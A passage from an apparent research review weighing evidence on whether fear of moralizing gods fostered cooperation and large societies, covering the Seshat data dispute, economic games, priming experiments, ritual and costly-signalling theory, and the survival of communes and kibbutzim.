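That estimate needs as much caution as the original. All but 12 of the 311 known observations record moralizing gods as present. A model fitted to such data will predict these gods nearly everywhere, including among peoples who left no texts and may have differed from those who did. Beheim and colleagues showed that the 2019 data could not establish that societies grew first, but they did not show that the gods came first.

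Evidence from recent small societies gives some reason to doubt that the blanks mean moralizing gods were absent. Purzycki and others found that people in several societies tend to think local gods punish theft, murder and deceit, even when those gods are not officially moral. The Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, think two of their deities care about such wrongs, and the researchers found no sign that direct contact with missionaries explained this belief. Beheim and colleagues cite a review of 18 hunter-gatherer societies, all of which believed in some supernatural punishment for antisocial behaviour. Turchin and colleagues interpret the same review differently, because the spirits it describes were thought to punish breaches of taboo more consistently than wrongs against other people.

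*Nature* retracted the 2019 paper in July 2021 at its authors' request. In the notice, which Retraction Watch reproduces, they accepted that they should have labelled the earlier entries "absent" or "inferred absent" in the data itself rather than converting unknowns during the analysis. They maintained that improved data still strongly supported their conclusions, but said the differences from the original were large enough to require a retraction. Beheim told Retraction Watch that he had objected less to the conclusion than to the failure to report how much data was missing.

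### War, farming and a second analysis

The Seshat team then replaced the single yes-or-no entry in its religious data with seven, in *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021). These record, for example, whether the gods' main concern is how people treat each other, whether punishment is certain, whether it falls on the guilty person or the whole group, and whether rulers are subject to it. A religion with all seven features scores 1, and each missing feature halves the score, so a religion with five of the seven scores 0.25.

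The team first compared dates. Nineteen regions passed a complexity level equivalent to about 200,000 people, and the shift from weakly to strongly moralizing religion came about 300 years later on average. Then they looked for causes with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. Simplified, the equation was

belief now = *a* + *b* × (belief a century ago) + *c* × (belief in nearby regions) + *h* × (belief among speakers of related languages) + *g* × (possible cause a century ago) + error.

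Each possible cause had its own coefficient, *g*. A positive *g* for cavalry, for instance, means that in regions with mounted soldiers, religion became more moralizing over the following century than expected from its past level and from neighbouring regions. Cavalry, productive farming and advanced weapons all had positive effects, and herding had a weaker positive effect. Social complexity had no additional effect once the equation included these factors.

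The team also reversed the equation, making complexity the outcome. Cavalry, weapons and farming again had positive effects. The estimate for moralizing religion was slightly negative (−0.038, compared with 0.073 for cavalry on the same scale) and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers inferred that moralizing religion and large societies don't cause each other, but are correlated because war and farming promote both. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022), the corrected version of the retracted work, reported that the original main finding held.

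Their explanation for the role of war begins around 1000 BC, when nomads of the steppe north of the Black Sea learned to fight on horseback with short, powerful bows. Farming states within the nomads' reach had to raise much larger armies to survive. Societies whose members cooperated were more likely to last, and so were the institutions that held them together, including religious ones.

Turchin and colleagues admit that there is little direct evidence that militarization makes people believe in moralizing punishment, and that their measures of warfare may stand in for some other process, which could be contact across Eurasia. The Americas had no cavalry until Europeans brought horses, and Seshat's experts judged moralizing punishment to be minimal or absent in five of the seven American religions in the sample. Buddhism, Christianity and Islam spread across the same continents as cavalry.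 The equation adjusts for distance and language, but cavalry may still partly indicate whether a society was in the Old World or the Americas.

### The dispute over the new data

Lightner, Bendixen and Purzycki (2022), in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, argued that every step of the new study, from data to reporting, made it impossible to test the hypothesis. They said that the team had merely relabeled most of its missing values as "inferred absences", which left the old problem unsolved. They also argued that data alone cannot reveal the direction of causation, so researchers must first assume a causal structure that includes why some data are missing.

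Turchin and colleagues answered the first charge by saying that their critics had overlooked 210 pages of historical narrative and 219 pages of tables justifying the codes. They left the code as "unknown" where experts knew too little, as with the Mande people of the inland Niger Delta. They had also found some moralizing punishment in small societies with little or no writing, including Iceland around 930, the Sakha of Siberia, and Hawaii from about 1000. Beheim had cited Hawaii as one example because the 2019 data recorded moralizing gods there only from the arrival of Europeans.

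The new codes are clearly better than the blanks they replaced, but some rest on large inferences. For the Paris Basin from 3200 BC to 27 BC, the experts inferred that the gods' main concern was not how people treated each other, because no known polytheistic religion of pre-Christian Europe had that concern. They also inferred that gods punished individual oath-breakers, because old oath formulas across the Indo-European languages suggest it. Both are reasonable guesses by specialists, but they cover three thousand years with little direct evidence. The team reran the analysis without the inferred entries and reported the same overall result, but this also removed many of the small societies that the question is about.

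Turchin replied in *Big Gods and Big Societies* that dated evidence can test causal claims that a snapshot cannot. If a theory says that X causes Y, and Y repeatedly changes before X, the theory is wrong. He called the result a "decisive rejection" of every variant of the hypothesis and noted that none of its supporters had written a commentary on the study. Michael Weissman, a reader, answered on the same page that modern causal methods can also handle time. He added that the critics' main point survived, which was that whether evidence exists depends on the things under study. Large, literate societies leave more of it. Turchin's rule about order is sound, but it needs reliable dates for both X and Y, and the dates for X, belief in moralizing gods, are less reliable.

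The team also partly answered this objection by repeating the analysis with the first trace of *any* moralizing feature, which appeared on average about a thousand years before religions mainly concerned with morality. These early traces did not predict faster growth in complexity either. This is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis so far, because it does not depend on strict criteria that assign moralizing gods a late date.

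By the team's own coding, some fear of supernatural punishment existed in Latium, the area around Rome, and in the Paris Basin long before either had a large society. The team can therefore say only that religion centrally concerned with how people treat each other came late.

The team's more recent work supports the same conclusion. In *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward*, Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) answered three more critiques of the 2019 paper. The Complexity Science Hub's *Seshat History of Moralizing Religion* describes religion's focus on morality as more recent than belief in spirits, life after death and rituals to please the gods. All these studies share a databank and some authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

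### Evidence from the Pacific

In 2015, Joseph Watts of the University of Auckland and colleagues studied the question without relying on ancient texts, by comparing Austronesian peoples, whose related languages stretch from Madagascar to Easter Island. *Pulotu*, the article introducing their database, describes the method, which uses a family tree of languages to reconstruct what the ancestors of these peoples were like. If people on two islands with closely related languages both fear punishing spirits, but only one island has chiefs who rule over other chiefs, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestors already feared the spirits and that the higher chiefs came later on one island. By comparing many such branches, researchers can estimate which trait usually came first and avoid counting a custom shared by twenty closely related peoples as twenty separate inventions.

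Scientific American's *Complex Societies Evolved without Belief in All-Powerful Deity* reports that a general belief in supernatural punishment tended to come before political complexity, but belief in supreme moralizing gods came after it. According to Nautilus, 37 of the 96 cultures had the general belief, 22 were politically complex, and only six had a supreme moralizing god. Those six cultures, mostly in Southeast Asia, are a small sample for drawing any conclusion about supreme gods.

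The general belief also seems to have been far from indispensable. Beheim and colleagues count moralizing supernatural punishment in 27 of the 74 less complex societies in this dataset (36%). If the two counts use the same definition, about ten of the 22 complex societies (45%) had it. More than half of the complex societies apparently did without it, unless missionaries and travellers failed to record it. The result also depends on the reconstructed tree, and Turchin and colleagues warn that such methods can be very sensitive to their assumptions.

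In the Pacific study, "complex" means having several levels of chiefs, which is far short of an empire of a million people, so the Pacific result and the later Seshat codes can both be right. Many small societies already had local spirits who punished some wrongs, and gods with universal moral authority mostly came after states. The two bodies of evidence differ on whether the local spirits helped societies grow. The order of events in the Austronesian data is compatible with such help, but Seshat's regression showed no sign of it.

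### Needed later

A belief that arrives after a society has grown cannot have caused that growth, but it may still become necessary afterwards. In the coin game, suppose that ten villagers watch each other closely enough that a free rider expects to lose 9 coins, more than the 8 that cheating saves. They will pay without believing in a god. Then a king conquers a hundred such villages and asks their thousand inhabitants to pay into one pot. Cheating now saves almost 10 coins, but the king's officials are so thinly spread that a free rider expects to lose only 6. If the villagers come to believe in a god whose punishment they reckon at 5 coins, the expected loss rises to 11 and they will pay. If a reformer then abolished the belief because it came after the kingdom was built, they would stop paying.

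A value that appears after a society grows may still be needed. The timing fits that explanation just as well as the one in the table of four cases near the start of this report, that the value was useless or harmful.

Seshat's researchers have allowed for this possibility. Whitehouse and colleagues wrote in 2019 that moralizing gods might be necessary to maintain cooperation in very large societies, perhaps because an empire of many peoples needs an authority above all of them. Even in their 2022 reply, Turchin and colleagues thought it plausible that mounted warfare helped spread moralizing religion and that both then contributed to further growth. This is hard to reconcile with their regression, in which moralizing religion did not contribute to growth.

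The regression does count against a strong form of the later Big Gods hypothesis, in which belief in such gods steadily makes societies more complex. It is weaker evidence on whether that belief prevents collapse, because a belief that merely kept a large society from shrinking would produce little growth for the equation to detect. Complexity is also not the same as cooperation, since an empire can have taxes, officials and a census because its subjects fear its soldiers.

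Comparing large societies with and without moralizing gods would help show whether such gods became necessary, but few early large societies lacked them. Of the ten regions in the 2019 data with no evidence of moralizing gods before colonial rule, only one, the seat of the Inca Empire, had passed the threshold of about a million people. The Spanish destroyed that empire within about a century of its rise, too soon to tell whether it could have lasted without such gods.

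## Do people who believe in a punishing god cooperate more?

Researchers can't test how the Inca Empire would have fared with different gods, but they can ask living people what their gods see and punish, and then compare how those people treat strangers when nobody is looking. If people who fear a punishing god treat strangers better than people who don't, the difference gives a first idea of how much cooperation could weaken if that fear were lost. If they treat strangers no better, losing the fear should do little harm.

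### Thirty coins and a die

Much of the evidence comes from the random allocation game. A player sits alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die that shows one of two colours. The player keeps the money in one cup, and the money in the other goes to an unnamed person of the same religion in a distant place. For each coin, the player thinks of a cup and then rolls the die. If one colour comes up, the coin should go into that cup, and if the other colour comes up, it should go into the other cup.

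A player who dislikes the roll can cheat by pretending to have thought of the other cup, and no observer could tell. But a fair die assigns about half the coins to each cup whatever the player was thinking, so honest players put 15 coins on average into the stranger's cup.

Suppose that 100 people play and the stranger's cup gets 13 coins on average. One player with 13 coins in that cup wouldn't look suspicious, since an honest player ends up with 13 or fewer there about 29% of the time. But luck largely cancels out over 3,000 rolls, and the chance that 100 honest players would average 13 or less is far below one in a billion. Some of them must have cheated, and the strangers lost about 200 of the 1,500 coins they should have had. The average doesn't show how many people cheated, because it would be almost the same whether every player kept two coins too many or 13 players kept all 30 coins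 and the other 87 were honest.

In a second version, one cup is for a person of the same religion in the player's own community and the other is for the distant stranger, so an uneven result shows favouritism towards neighbours.

The game leaves out much of what cooperation usually involves. Players don't build anything together, and a cheat takes from one stranger instead of a common pot. But honesty costs players money, which is also the central feature of the ten-person coin game. And since no person can catch a cheat, any fear of punishment must come from something other than the risk of being caught by people.

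### Eight communities, then fifteen

*Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project* (Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues, 2016) covers 591 people in eight communities who played the game. They included Hindus in Fiji and Mauritius, Christians in a Brazilian fishing village, and Buddhists in the Siberian city of Kyzyl, whose distant stranger lived in a town about four hours away by car. The stakes were roughly a day's local wage, except among the Hadza, who use little cash and played for maize. After the games, the team asked players about whichever local god seemed most concerned with how people treat each other. Players who said this god knew what people did and punished them for mistreating others had been fairer to distant strangers of their own religion.

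Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019), in *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, added more players, for a total of 2,228 people in 15 populations. That total includes the first study's 591 players, so the second study is not an independent check on the first. They asked each player four yes-or-no questions about whether the god could and would watch and punish people, and averaged the answers into a score from 0 (all no) to 1 (all yes). They also used a dictator game, in which players divide ten coins between two cups as they like, without a die.

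The table shows how allocations to the second person named in each row differed between players who scored 0 and players who scored 1. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, roughly the values consistent with the data.

| Whose cups | Random allocation game: odds of a coin going to the second person | Dictator game: coins out of ten for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Self, or distant person of same religion | × 1.26 (1.06 to 1.49) | +1.25 (0.25 to 2.24) |
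| Neighbour, or distant person of same religion | × 1.22 (1.03 to 1.45) | +0.89 (0.07 to 1.70) |
| Self, or person of another religion | × 1.08 (0.79 to 1.49) | +1.23 (0.08 to 2.39) |
| Distant person of same religion, or person of another religion | × 0.90 (0.66 to 1.24) | −0.33 (−1.20 to 0.54) |

To see what 1.26 means, suppose a group averages 13 of 30 coins in the distant stranger's cup. The odds that a given coin lands there are 13 to 17, or about 0.76. Multiplying by 1.26 gives odds of 0.96, or 14.7 coins. Believing in a god who both watches and punishes, rather than one who does neither, is therefore associated with 1.7 more coins, which almost eliminates the cheating. But few communities contain both extremes, and in some the top score was also the most common. One extra "yes" out of four is associated with only about 0.4 more coins.

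The result held after several adjustments. Belief that the god rewards people had no stable effect, and neither did belief in the powers of lesser local spirits, such as the garden spirits of Tanna in Vanuatu. That fits the case of the Mentawai Crocodile Spirit, which cares only about sharing within the clan. The players' relationship with the police did not explain the result either. However, that adjustment doesn't show whether fear of a god still matters where courts are strong, because people can be on good terms with police who seldom catch anyone.

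The estimate of 1.26 comes from only 602 of the players, in 12 populations, because Lang and colleagues' fullest analysis needed many facts about each player. It is also a correlation. People who describe their god as strict may have had strict parents, or they may attend worship more often, in which case the ritual could matter more than the belief. Players described their gods after the games, so how they had just played might have influenced their answers.

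### Members of other religions

A large modern society contains people of many religions and none, so it needs people to be fair to those outside their own religion as well as those within it. Lang and colleagues had predicted that fear of a god would not stop players from favouring themselves over someone of another religion, and that it would make them favour a distant person of their own religion over an outsider.

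The results were mixed. In the die game, players who believed in a more punitive god were not reliably fairer to outsiders. In the dictator game, they gave outsiders up to 1.23 coins more at their own expense, but this result was clear only after the researchers adjusted for how close and similar players felt to the other group. When players chose between a distant person of the same religion and an outsider, the estimates from both games suggested less for the outsider, but neither could be distinguished from zero. Belief in a punishing god tended to go with more coins for outsiders at Christian sites and fewer elsewhere. The researchers warn that they would need larger samples, and data from other religions that seek converts, to be sure of this pattern.

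The researchers also chose outsiders who were not in direct conflict with the players' own group, so the games can't show how fear of a god affects the way people treat an enemy. If that fear makes people fairer within their group and harsher towards rivals, losing it could reduce cooperation within groups and make cooperation between rival groups easier.

### Does it matter what the god cares about?

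If the Big Gods hypothesis is right, players who think their god is angered by immorality should be fairer than players who think the same god is angered by missed prayers.

Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues tested this in *Gods are watching and so what*, using the same data. Asking whether a god minds theft, lying and murder invites a "yes", and answers to those three questions had not consistently predicted fair play. So the researchers used a more open question, which asked players to list what angered their god. They counted an item as moral if it concerned harm or benefit to other people, then compared players whose lists were entirely moral with players whose lists contained no moral items.

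The moral content of players' lists made no reliable difference. When players in the die game chose between themselves and a stranger, four communities showed a difference of around five percentage points in the predicted direction, or about 1.5 coins out of 30. But these estimates were compatible with little or no effect, and in most other communities the difference was near zero or slightly negative. Among the Hadza, players who gave a more moral list were, if anything, more likely to leave the stranger nothing in the dictator game. Counting only offences involving property and exchange gave similar results. Players who saw their god as more knowing and readier to punish still tended to play more fairly.

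Bendixen and colleagues suggest that the games may be too artificial to make players think of the god. A farmer who believes that God punishes people for moving a boundary stone may not connect God with coloured dice. Another possibility is that everyone in a community knows that the god hates cheating, so the lists differ only in what people happen to mention first. The hypothesis could still be true if either explanation is right, but the result is still a problem for it. If people who believe in a watching, punishing god are fairer whatever they think the god punishes, something else about them may explain their fairness.

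If fear of divine punishment does make people fairer, a chatbot could weaken that effect by keeping a religion's ethics and its loving god but leaving out hell because it seems cruel. Of these three parts, only hell predicted fair play in these studies.

### Reminding people of God

Religious priming experiments can get closer to causes. Researchers show some participants religious words, pictures or places and others neutral ones, then compare how the two groups behave. Norenzayan and Shariff (2008), in *The origin and evolution of religious prosociality*, reported that religious reminders reduced cheating and increased generosity towards anonymous strangers.

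Later work made this less certain. Shariff, Willard and colleagues (2015), in *Religious Priming*, pooled the experiments and found a positive effect overall, but no reliable effect among non-religious people, as one would expect if the reminders activate a belief people already hold. But experiments that find nothing are less likely to be published, so the published average may be too high. *Meta-analyses are no substitute for registered replications* reanalysed the data with two standard corrections for publication bias. One attributed the whole effect to that bias, while the other still found an effect. Reanalysing old studies could not settle the question, so the paper called for new experiments with methods fixed in advance. Gomes and McCullough (2015) ran one with several hundred people, repeating an experiment in which participants unscramble sentences containing words such as "divine"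 and then play a dictator game. They found no effect on giving.

At many sites, Lang and colleagues also reminded some players of the moralizing god by having them play inside a temple or at a table with religious pictures or objects on it. In choices between themselves or a neighbour and a distant person of their own religion, these players played much like those who saw no reminders. The researchers suggest that most players were already close to an even split, which left little room for improvement. The cups, which named the recipients' religion, may also have reminded everyone of God. When the other cup belonged to someone of a different religion, the reminders raised the odds of giving that person a coin by about a tenth, although the researchers had predicted no such effect.

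People also imagine God in different ways. According to *Religion and Morality*, people who feel close to a loving god are less likely to support the death penalty, while those who see God as a powerful dispenser of justice are more likely to. A picture of a church may remind one participant of forgiveness and another of hell, and averaging their results could hide an effect on each.

### The Ik and their Earth spirits

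In 1972 the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who had lived among the Ik of north-eastern Uganda during a severe famine, called this mountain people of about four thousand "the loveless people". Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, found that the Ik regularly shared food, water and clothes, and concluded that sharing had returned once there was enough to share.

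Many Ik also believe in Earth spirits who bring trouble to people who don't share. The researchers gave each of 120 adults 20 coins, worth about a day's wage, to divide with an anonymous member of the community. They split the players into four groups of 30. One group heard only the rules. Another first answered questions about the spirits, including whether they cause trouble for people who don't share. A third learned that the recipient was in need, perhaps old and hungry. The last group answered the questions and also learned that the recipient was in need.

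Neither questions about the spirits nor the recipient's need significantly changed how much people gave. Only the group that got both gave significantly more than the group that heard just the rules. This could mean that people believe the spirits punish refusing someone in need, and that a reminder works only when it matches what the spirits punish. That would fit Bendixen and colleagues' suspicion that the standard games are too far from everyday life. But these two groups differed in both the questions and the recipient's need, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the questions about the spirits. The groups of 30 were also small, and players who had just been asked about punishment for not sharing could easily guess what the researcher hoped to see.

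Reminders may in any case be the wrong way to test what would happen if people stopped believing. They show whether thinking about a god for a few minutes changes what someone does next. A person who grew up fearing hell may have become honest by habit, and would be equally honest with or without seeing a picture of a temple. The reminder would have no effect even though the belief had made them honest, and if they dropped the belief, honesty would first decline among their children.

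### What people report and what they do

A much larger body of research compares more and less religious people. Kelly, Kramer and Shariff's *Religiosity Predicts Prosociality, Especially When Measured by Self-Report* combined 701 results on 811,663 people from almost 60 years of studies. Religious people were somewhat kinder and more helpful overall, but the correlation was about 0.15 when people described their own behaviour and about 0.06 when researchers observed it. A correlation of 0.06 means that religiosity accounts for less than half a percent of the variation between people in the observed behaviour.

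Religious people may overstate their kindness, perhaps because their religion gives them more reason to want to be kind. Laboratory tasks may also miss what they do elsewhere, such as visiting sick members of their congregation. Kelly and colleagues studied religiosity in general, so their average includes people whose god never punishes anyone. That makes it a poor measure of the fear of punishment, but it is still a reason not to rely on surveys in which believers express stronger disapproval of tax cheats.

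Norenzayan and Shariff noted in 2008 that, in experiments that measured actual behaviour, religious people were more generous mainly when their reputation was at stake. This suggests that being watched by other people explains part of the generosity that believers credit to God. A study by Ge and colleagues, which Bendixen and colleagues cite, found no clear link between belief in supernatural punishment and donations in games across several communities.

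Assigning religion at random is the best way to separate its effects from the traits of people who choose it, and Bryan, Choi and Karlan came close to doing this in *Randomizing Religion* (2021). They worked with an evangelical charity that taught thousands of very poor households in the Philippines, and randomly chose which communities received lessons in Christian values and theology. Six months after the programme ended, households that had received the religious lessons were more religious and had higher incomes. They did not consume more or report greater satisfaction with life, and they ranked themselves lower relative to their neighbours.

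The trial shows that religious teaching can change how people live, but it mainly measured how the households themselves fared, not how they treated strangers. Nearly everyone in the Philippines already believed in God, so the programme mostly strengthened or redirected existing belief. Creating or removing belief could have quite different effects.

### Preaching as a way to control others

Fear of gods had only a small effect on behaviour in the experiments, yet many societies have gods who punish wrongdoing. *Prosocial religions as folk-technologies of mutual policing* (Fitouchi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that does not require the belief to make people cooperate. People want others to cooperate, either to exploit them or to gain a good reputation by defending the common interest. They also assume that others would cheat less if they feared punishment from a god,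 so they endorse the belief to influence them. When people distrust one another and all do this, the whole community ends up professing a god who punishes cheats.

The ten-person coin game shows how preaching about an angry god could benefit the preacher. Each player who gives adds 2 coins to everyone's payout, so a player who persuades three others to give gains 6 coins, whether or not the persuader gives. Preaching is worthwhile if the effort costs less than 6 coins, even for a preacher who privately doubts that the god exists. The preacher only has to expect the sermon to work. If the three were going to give anyway, the preacher will probably credit the sermon and preach again.

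The grandmother who tells a boy that God saw him steal fits this account well. She has a reason to say it as long as she thinks it will stop him, and she can't easily find out whether it does. Fitouchi and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain religions that extract wealth from the exploited, religions that benefit everyone, and religions in which belief itself becomes a moral duty. They also use it to explain why such religions have declined in modern societies, where people no longer think others need to fear a god in order to cooperate.

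One of the priming experiments described in *Religion and Morality* supports the policing part of the account. Participants saw religious words too briefly to notice them and then had the chance to punish unfair offers at a cost to themselves. Among those who had previously donated to a religious organization, the words strongly increased punishment. Religious thoughts apparently made these people stricter with others. This could help cooperation because even free riders who don't fear God would have reason to fear punishment by believers.

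### If the belief disappeared

On the first account, fear of a god makes people cooperate, and losing it should make them less fair unless something else takes its place. In the version of the game with a neighbour's cup, players with a less punitive god gave less to the stranger and more to the neighbour. So if the fear faded, people might become more loyal to their own communities and cheat outsiders more. Someone who measured only kindness between neighbours could mistake this loss of fairness for an improvement.

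Fitouchi and colleagues' account implies instead that people first come to trust others to behave, perhaps because courts work or life is secure, and then stop endorsing punishing gods because they no longer see the need. If so, cooperation should hold steady as belief declines, since the reasons for it were already in place.

That prediction applies to people who give up the belief on their own. If AI systems weaken it in a place where people still distrust each other, the demand for control will remain, and people will presumably look for other ways to satisfy it. They might call for harsher laws or more surveillance, or revive the belief in a new form. So even if this account is right, a painless decline of the belief in a trusting country is poor evidence of what would happen in a distrustful one.

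On this account, people endorse the idea of supernatural punishment whether or not it works. This is compatible with the belief being useful, since people who spread it to manipulate others might succeed.

Defenders of the first account can accept that individuals preach out of self-interest and argue that cultural group selection then determined which beliefs lasted, because groups did better when the preaching worked. They can also point to the private games, where players who described a stricter god were somewhat more honest when alone with a die. People who preach only to control others would have no reason to be honest there. Opponents of this account can reply that causation may run the other way, because people who care most about fairness may be the most attracted to a god who enforces it.

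Defenders respond that even a small effect can accumulate. Suppose people give slightly less each year than others gave the year before, because nobody wants to be the most generous. If they give 99% as much each year, giving is still at 90% of its original level after ten years. If they give 95% as much, it falls to 60%. A belief that made the difference between 99% and 95% would be hard to detect in a single afternoon of games but would still matter a great deal. However, the same arithmetic applies to every small influence on honesty, including ones that work against religion, and the games measured people only once.

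A decisive test would randomly assign children to grow up with or without belief in a punishing god, then observe for years how they treat strangers in private. Researchers cannot run that experiment, so the closest available evidence comes from societies that lost the belief.

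## Is it ritual, rather than belief, that keeps groups together?

People who fear a punishing god usually also pray, fast and meet others who do the same, so the games could not fully separate the effect of the fear from the effect of the meetings. In 1912 the sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that collective ritual binds a group together. If ritual does this regardless of what the participants believe, a society could lose its doctrines without much harm to cooperation, as long as people kept gathering.

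### How a costly demand keeps free riders out

Rituals take time and money, and some of them hurt. According to the theory of costly signalling, these burdens are useful to the group. If a ritual is easy for committed members to bear but hard for free riders, the committed will stay and the free riders will keep away.

In the ten-person coin game, an outsider has 10 coins. Someone who joins nine givers and also gives ends up with 20, a gain of 10. A free rider who joins them ends up with 28, a gain of 18. Now suppose the group requires its members to fast and to pray for two hours a day. This feels like losing 4 coins to a committed member and 19 to someone who is only pretending. A committed member still gains 6 by joining, but a free rider would lose 1 and so stays out.

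This works only if the demand costs committed people less than it costs free riders. If fasting and prayer cost everyone 12 coins, committed people would lose 2 by joining while free riders would still gain 6, so only free riders would join.

In *Why aren't we all Hutterites?* (2003), named after a strict Christian sect whose members share their property, the anthropologist Richard Sosis asked why the same fast would be less of a sacrifice for a believer than for a nonbeliever. *Signaling, Solidarity, and the Sacred* (Sosis and Alcorta, 2003) gives his answer that believers either find the ritual less of a burden or expect more from it, such as a pleasant afterlife. The theory therefore already gives doctrine some role.

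*Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* (Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues, 2025) tested this answer on 369 people. Some imagined taking part in Thaipusam Kavadi, a Tamil Hindu procession in which people walk for hours with pierced skin, and others imagined a hike with a heavy backpack. About 77% of Tamils thought the procession would hurt little or not at all, compared with 41% of Christians. But Tamils expected it to cost more money than Christians did, which contradicts the idea that believers simply see ritual as undemanding. The clearest difference was in the expected benefits. Tamils thought the procession more likely to cure illness, solve money troubles and drive out evil spirits, while the two groups expected similar benefits from the hike.

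The researchers conclude that expected benefits bring believers in, and that outsiders who expect no such benefits find the ritual too demanding to fake. But the most common answer in both groups was that taking part more intensely would not make the benefits any likelier, which doesn't fit this conclusion and makes it harder to explain why people choose the harsher forms. Tamil custom also discourages showing pain, which may have lowered the Tamils' estimates. In 2026 LEVYNA, the religion laboratory at Masaryk University in Brno where the Mauritian study originated, reported three more studies with 1,341 participants. They also support the view that committed and uncommitted people value the same signal differently.

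### What onlookers learn

Difficult or risky acts may also spread belief. If someone eats a mushroom after saying it is safe, they probably aren't lying. Henrich uses the term "credibility-enhancing displays" for acts that a person would be unlikely to do without holding a particular belief. He argues that people evolved to give more weight to beliefs that others back up in this way. If so, a child who watches her parents fast would come to believe in their god more readily than a child who only hears about him.

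According to signalling theory, parents who fast show their neighbours that they can be trusted. On Henrich's account, their fasting passes the belief on to their child. Both could be true, but Henrich's account makes practice and belief hard to separate, since a doctrine that nobody acts on would fade within a generation or two. His account also implies that a chatbot could explain the faith accurately but could not pass on belief in the same way, because it cannot fast.

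The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, one of the leaders of the Seshat research on moralizing gods, distinguishes two kinds of ritual. Rare, intense rituals, such as a painful initiation, leave vivid memories and bind together the usually small groups who go through them. Frequent, mild rituals, such as a weekly service, stir less emotion but teach everyone the same doctrine, so strangers in distant towns can recognize each other as members of one faith.

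If Whitehouse is right, losing doctrine should affect intense rituals differently from mild, frequent ones. Military boot camps and fraternity "hell weeks", which Sosis and Alcorta mention as secular rituals, seem to create loyalty without any god, though the loyalty is among people who suffered together. Large-scale cooperation depends more on the mild, frequent rituals, and teaching doctrine is much of what those rituals do.

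### Communes that lasted

Communes are a good place to test these ideas, because their members share work and often property, and anyone can slack off. In 2000 Sosis compared 200 nineteenth-century American communes. According to Sosis and Alcorta, a religious commune's odds of surviving any given year were about four times those of a secular one.

Odds are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of failing, so quadrupling the odds does not quadruple the probability. If a commune has an 84% chance of surviving each year, quadrupling its odds raises that chance only to 95%, but raises its chance of lasting ten years from 17% to 63%. These match the ten-year survival rates that Stephan and Stephan found in 1973 for 143 American communes, 17% for the secular ones and 63% for the religious.

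Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, searched historical accounts of 83 communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, for 22 kinds of requirement placed on members, including fasting, celibacy, surrendering one's belongings, and rules about coffee, meat and jewellery. The religious communes had seven on average and the secular ones three. Communes with more requirements lasted longer, even after the researchers adjusted for population and revenue. But when they analysed the two groups separately, they found this pattern only among the religious communes.

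One explanation is that people need a belief to make the sacrifices bearable. Sosis and Alcorta draw on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who argued that religious rituals rest on claims nobody can check, so the rituals survive disappointment. Members who give up coffee to make their commune prosper can check its accounts, but they have no such way to find out whether giving it up pleases God.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first appears. Thirty religious communes are a small sample. Secular communes asked so little of their members on average that few may have tried a very demanding regime. Long-lived communes also had more time to make rules and probably left more records of them, although that should have produced the same pattern among secular communes. And if the most devoted believers chose to join the strictest communes, their devotion, more than the rules, could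 explain why those communes lasted.

In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) followed 454 modern communes from 1995 to 2000. Over that period, 86% of the religious communes survived, compared with 78% of the others. But after adjusting for size, age, land ownership and other differences, the researchers found no statistically detectable effect of religion, shared meals or a joining fee on survival. Larger and older communes, and those that owned their land, were more likely to survive.

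Bader and colleagues present this as a correction of earlier work, but it doesn't show that religion made no difference. Missing data reduced the adjusted analysis to 233 communes, and the religious communes' odds of survival were still about 1.5 times those of the others, compared with about 1.8 times in the raw figures. Religious communes were also older on average, and if religion had helped them last longer, adjusting for age would hide part of its effect. The communes came from a directory that left out traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the most demanding communities in the country.

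### Prayer and shekels

Members of Israel's kibbutzim traditionally share all their income equally. Most kibbutzim are firmly secular, but 16 belong to a federation of Orthodox Jews. For *Does It Pay To Pray?*, Ruffle and Sosis (2003) had 558 members of 18 kibbutzim play a game in their own homes. Two anonymous members of the same kibbutz each decided how much to take from an envelope that held 100 shekels, then about $25. If their requests added up to more than 100, both got nothing. Otherwise the experimenters increased whatever was left by half and split it equally between them, so taking less was the cooperative choice. For example, if one player took 20 and the other 60, the remaining 20 became 30, and they finished with 35 and 75.

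Orthodox men must pray together three times a day. Orthodox women share the men's religion and most of its prohibitions, but their main rituals take place in private or at home. If shared ritual produces cooperation, the men should take less than the women.

| Players | Average taken (shekels) |
|---|---|
| Religious men | 29.9 |
| Religious men who attended synagogue daily | 27.2 |
| Religious men who attended less often | 33.1 |
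| Religious women | 33.7 |
| Secular men | 30.1 |
| Secular women | 30.5 |

The men did take less, and the daily worshippers accounted for the difference. Secular men and women played almost identically, so the gap among the religious members doesn't reflect a general difference between the sexes. Women who went to synagogue every week were no more cooperative than women who seldom went, perhaps because women aren't required to go and their neighbours therefore learn little from their attendance. These results are some of the best evidence that shared practice matters apart from belief.

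Ruffle and Sosis's kibbutz study has two large weaknesses. First, men who pray daily may have been more cooperative to begin with, as Ruffle and Sosis concede, and they may also believe more strongly than men who stay at home. Second, religious members as a whole took slightly more money than secular members, about 32 shekels compared with 30. The finding that daily worshippers took ten shekels less than secular members appears only after adjustments, including one for what each player expected the other to take. The comparison was a hard one for the religious kibbutzim, though, because they were matched with secular ones of similar wealth and communal spirit. Many secular kibbutzim were struggling, so the matched ones were among the most successful.

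Kibbutz members also did not extend this restraint to outsiders. In a related experiment, city residents playing each other took about 36 shekels on average, and kibbutz members paired with city residents took 35. A practice that holds a commune together may therefore do nothing for cooperation in a country of nine million.

The link between worship and cooperation does not hold everywhere, either. Ruffle and Sosis cite a 1992 experiment by Orbell and others with students in Utah and Oregon. Mormons in a largely Mormon town cooperated more if they went to church more often. Attendance made no difference among non-Mormons in the same town or among churchgoers in a less religious one. Whether students called themselves religious did not predict their cooperation.

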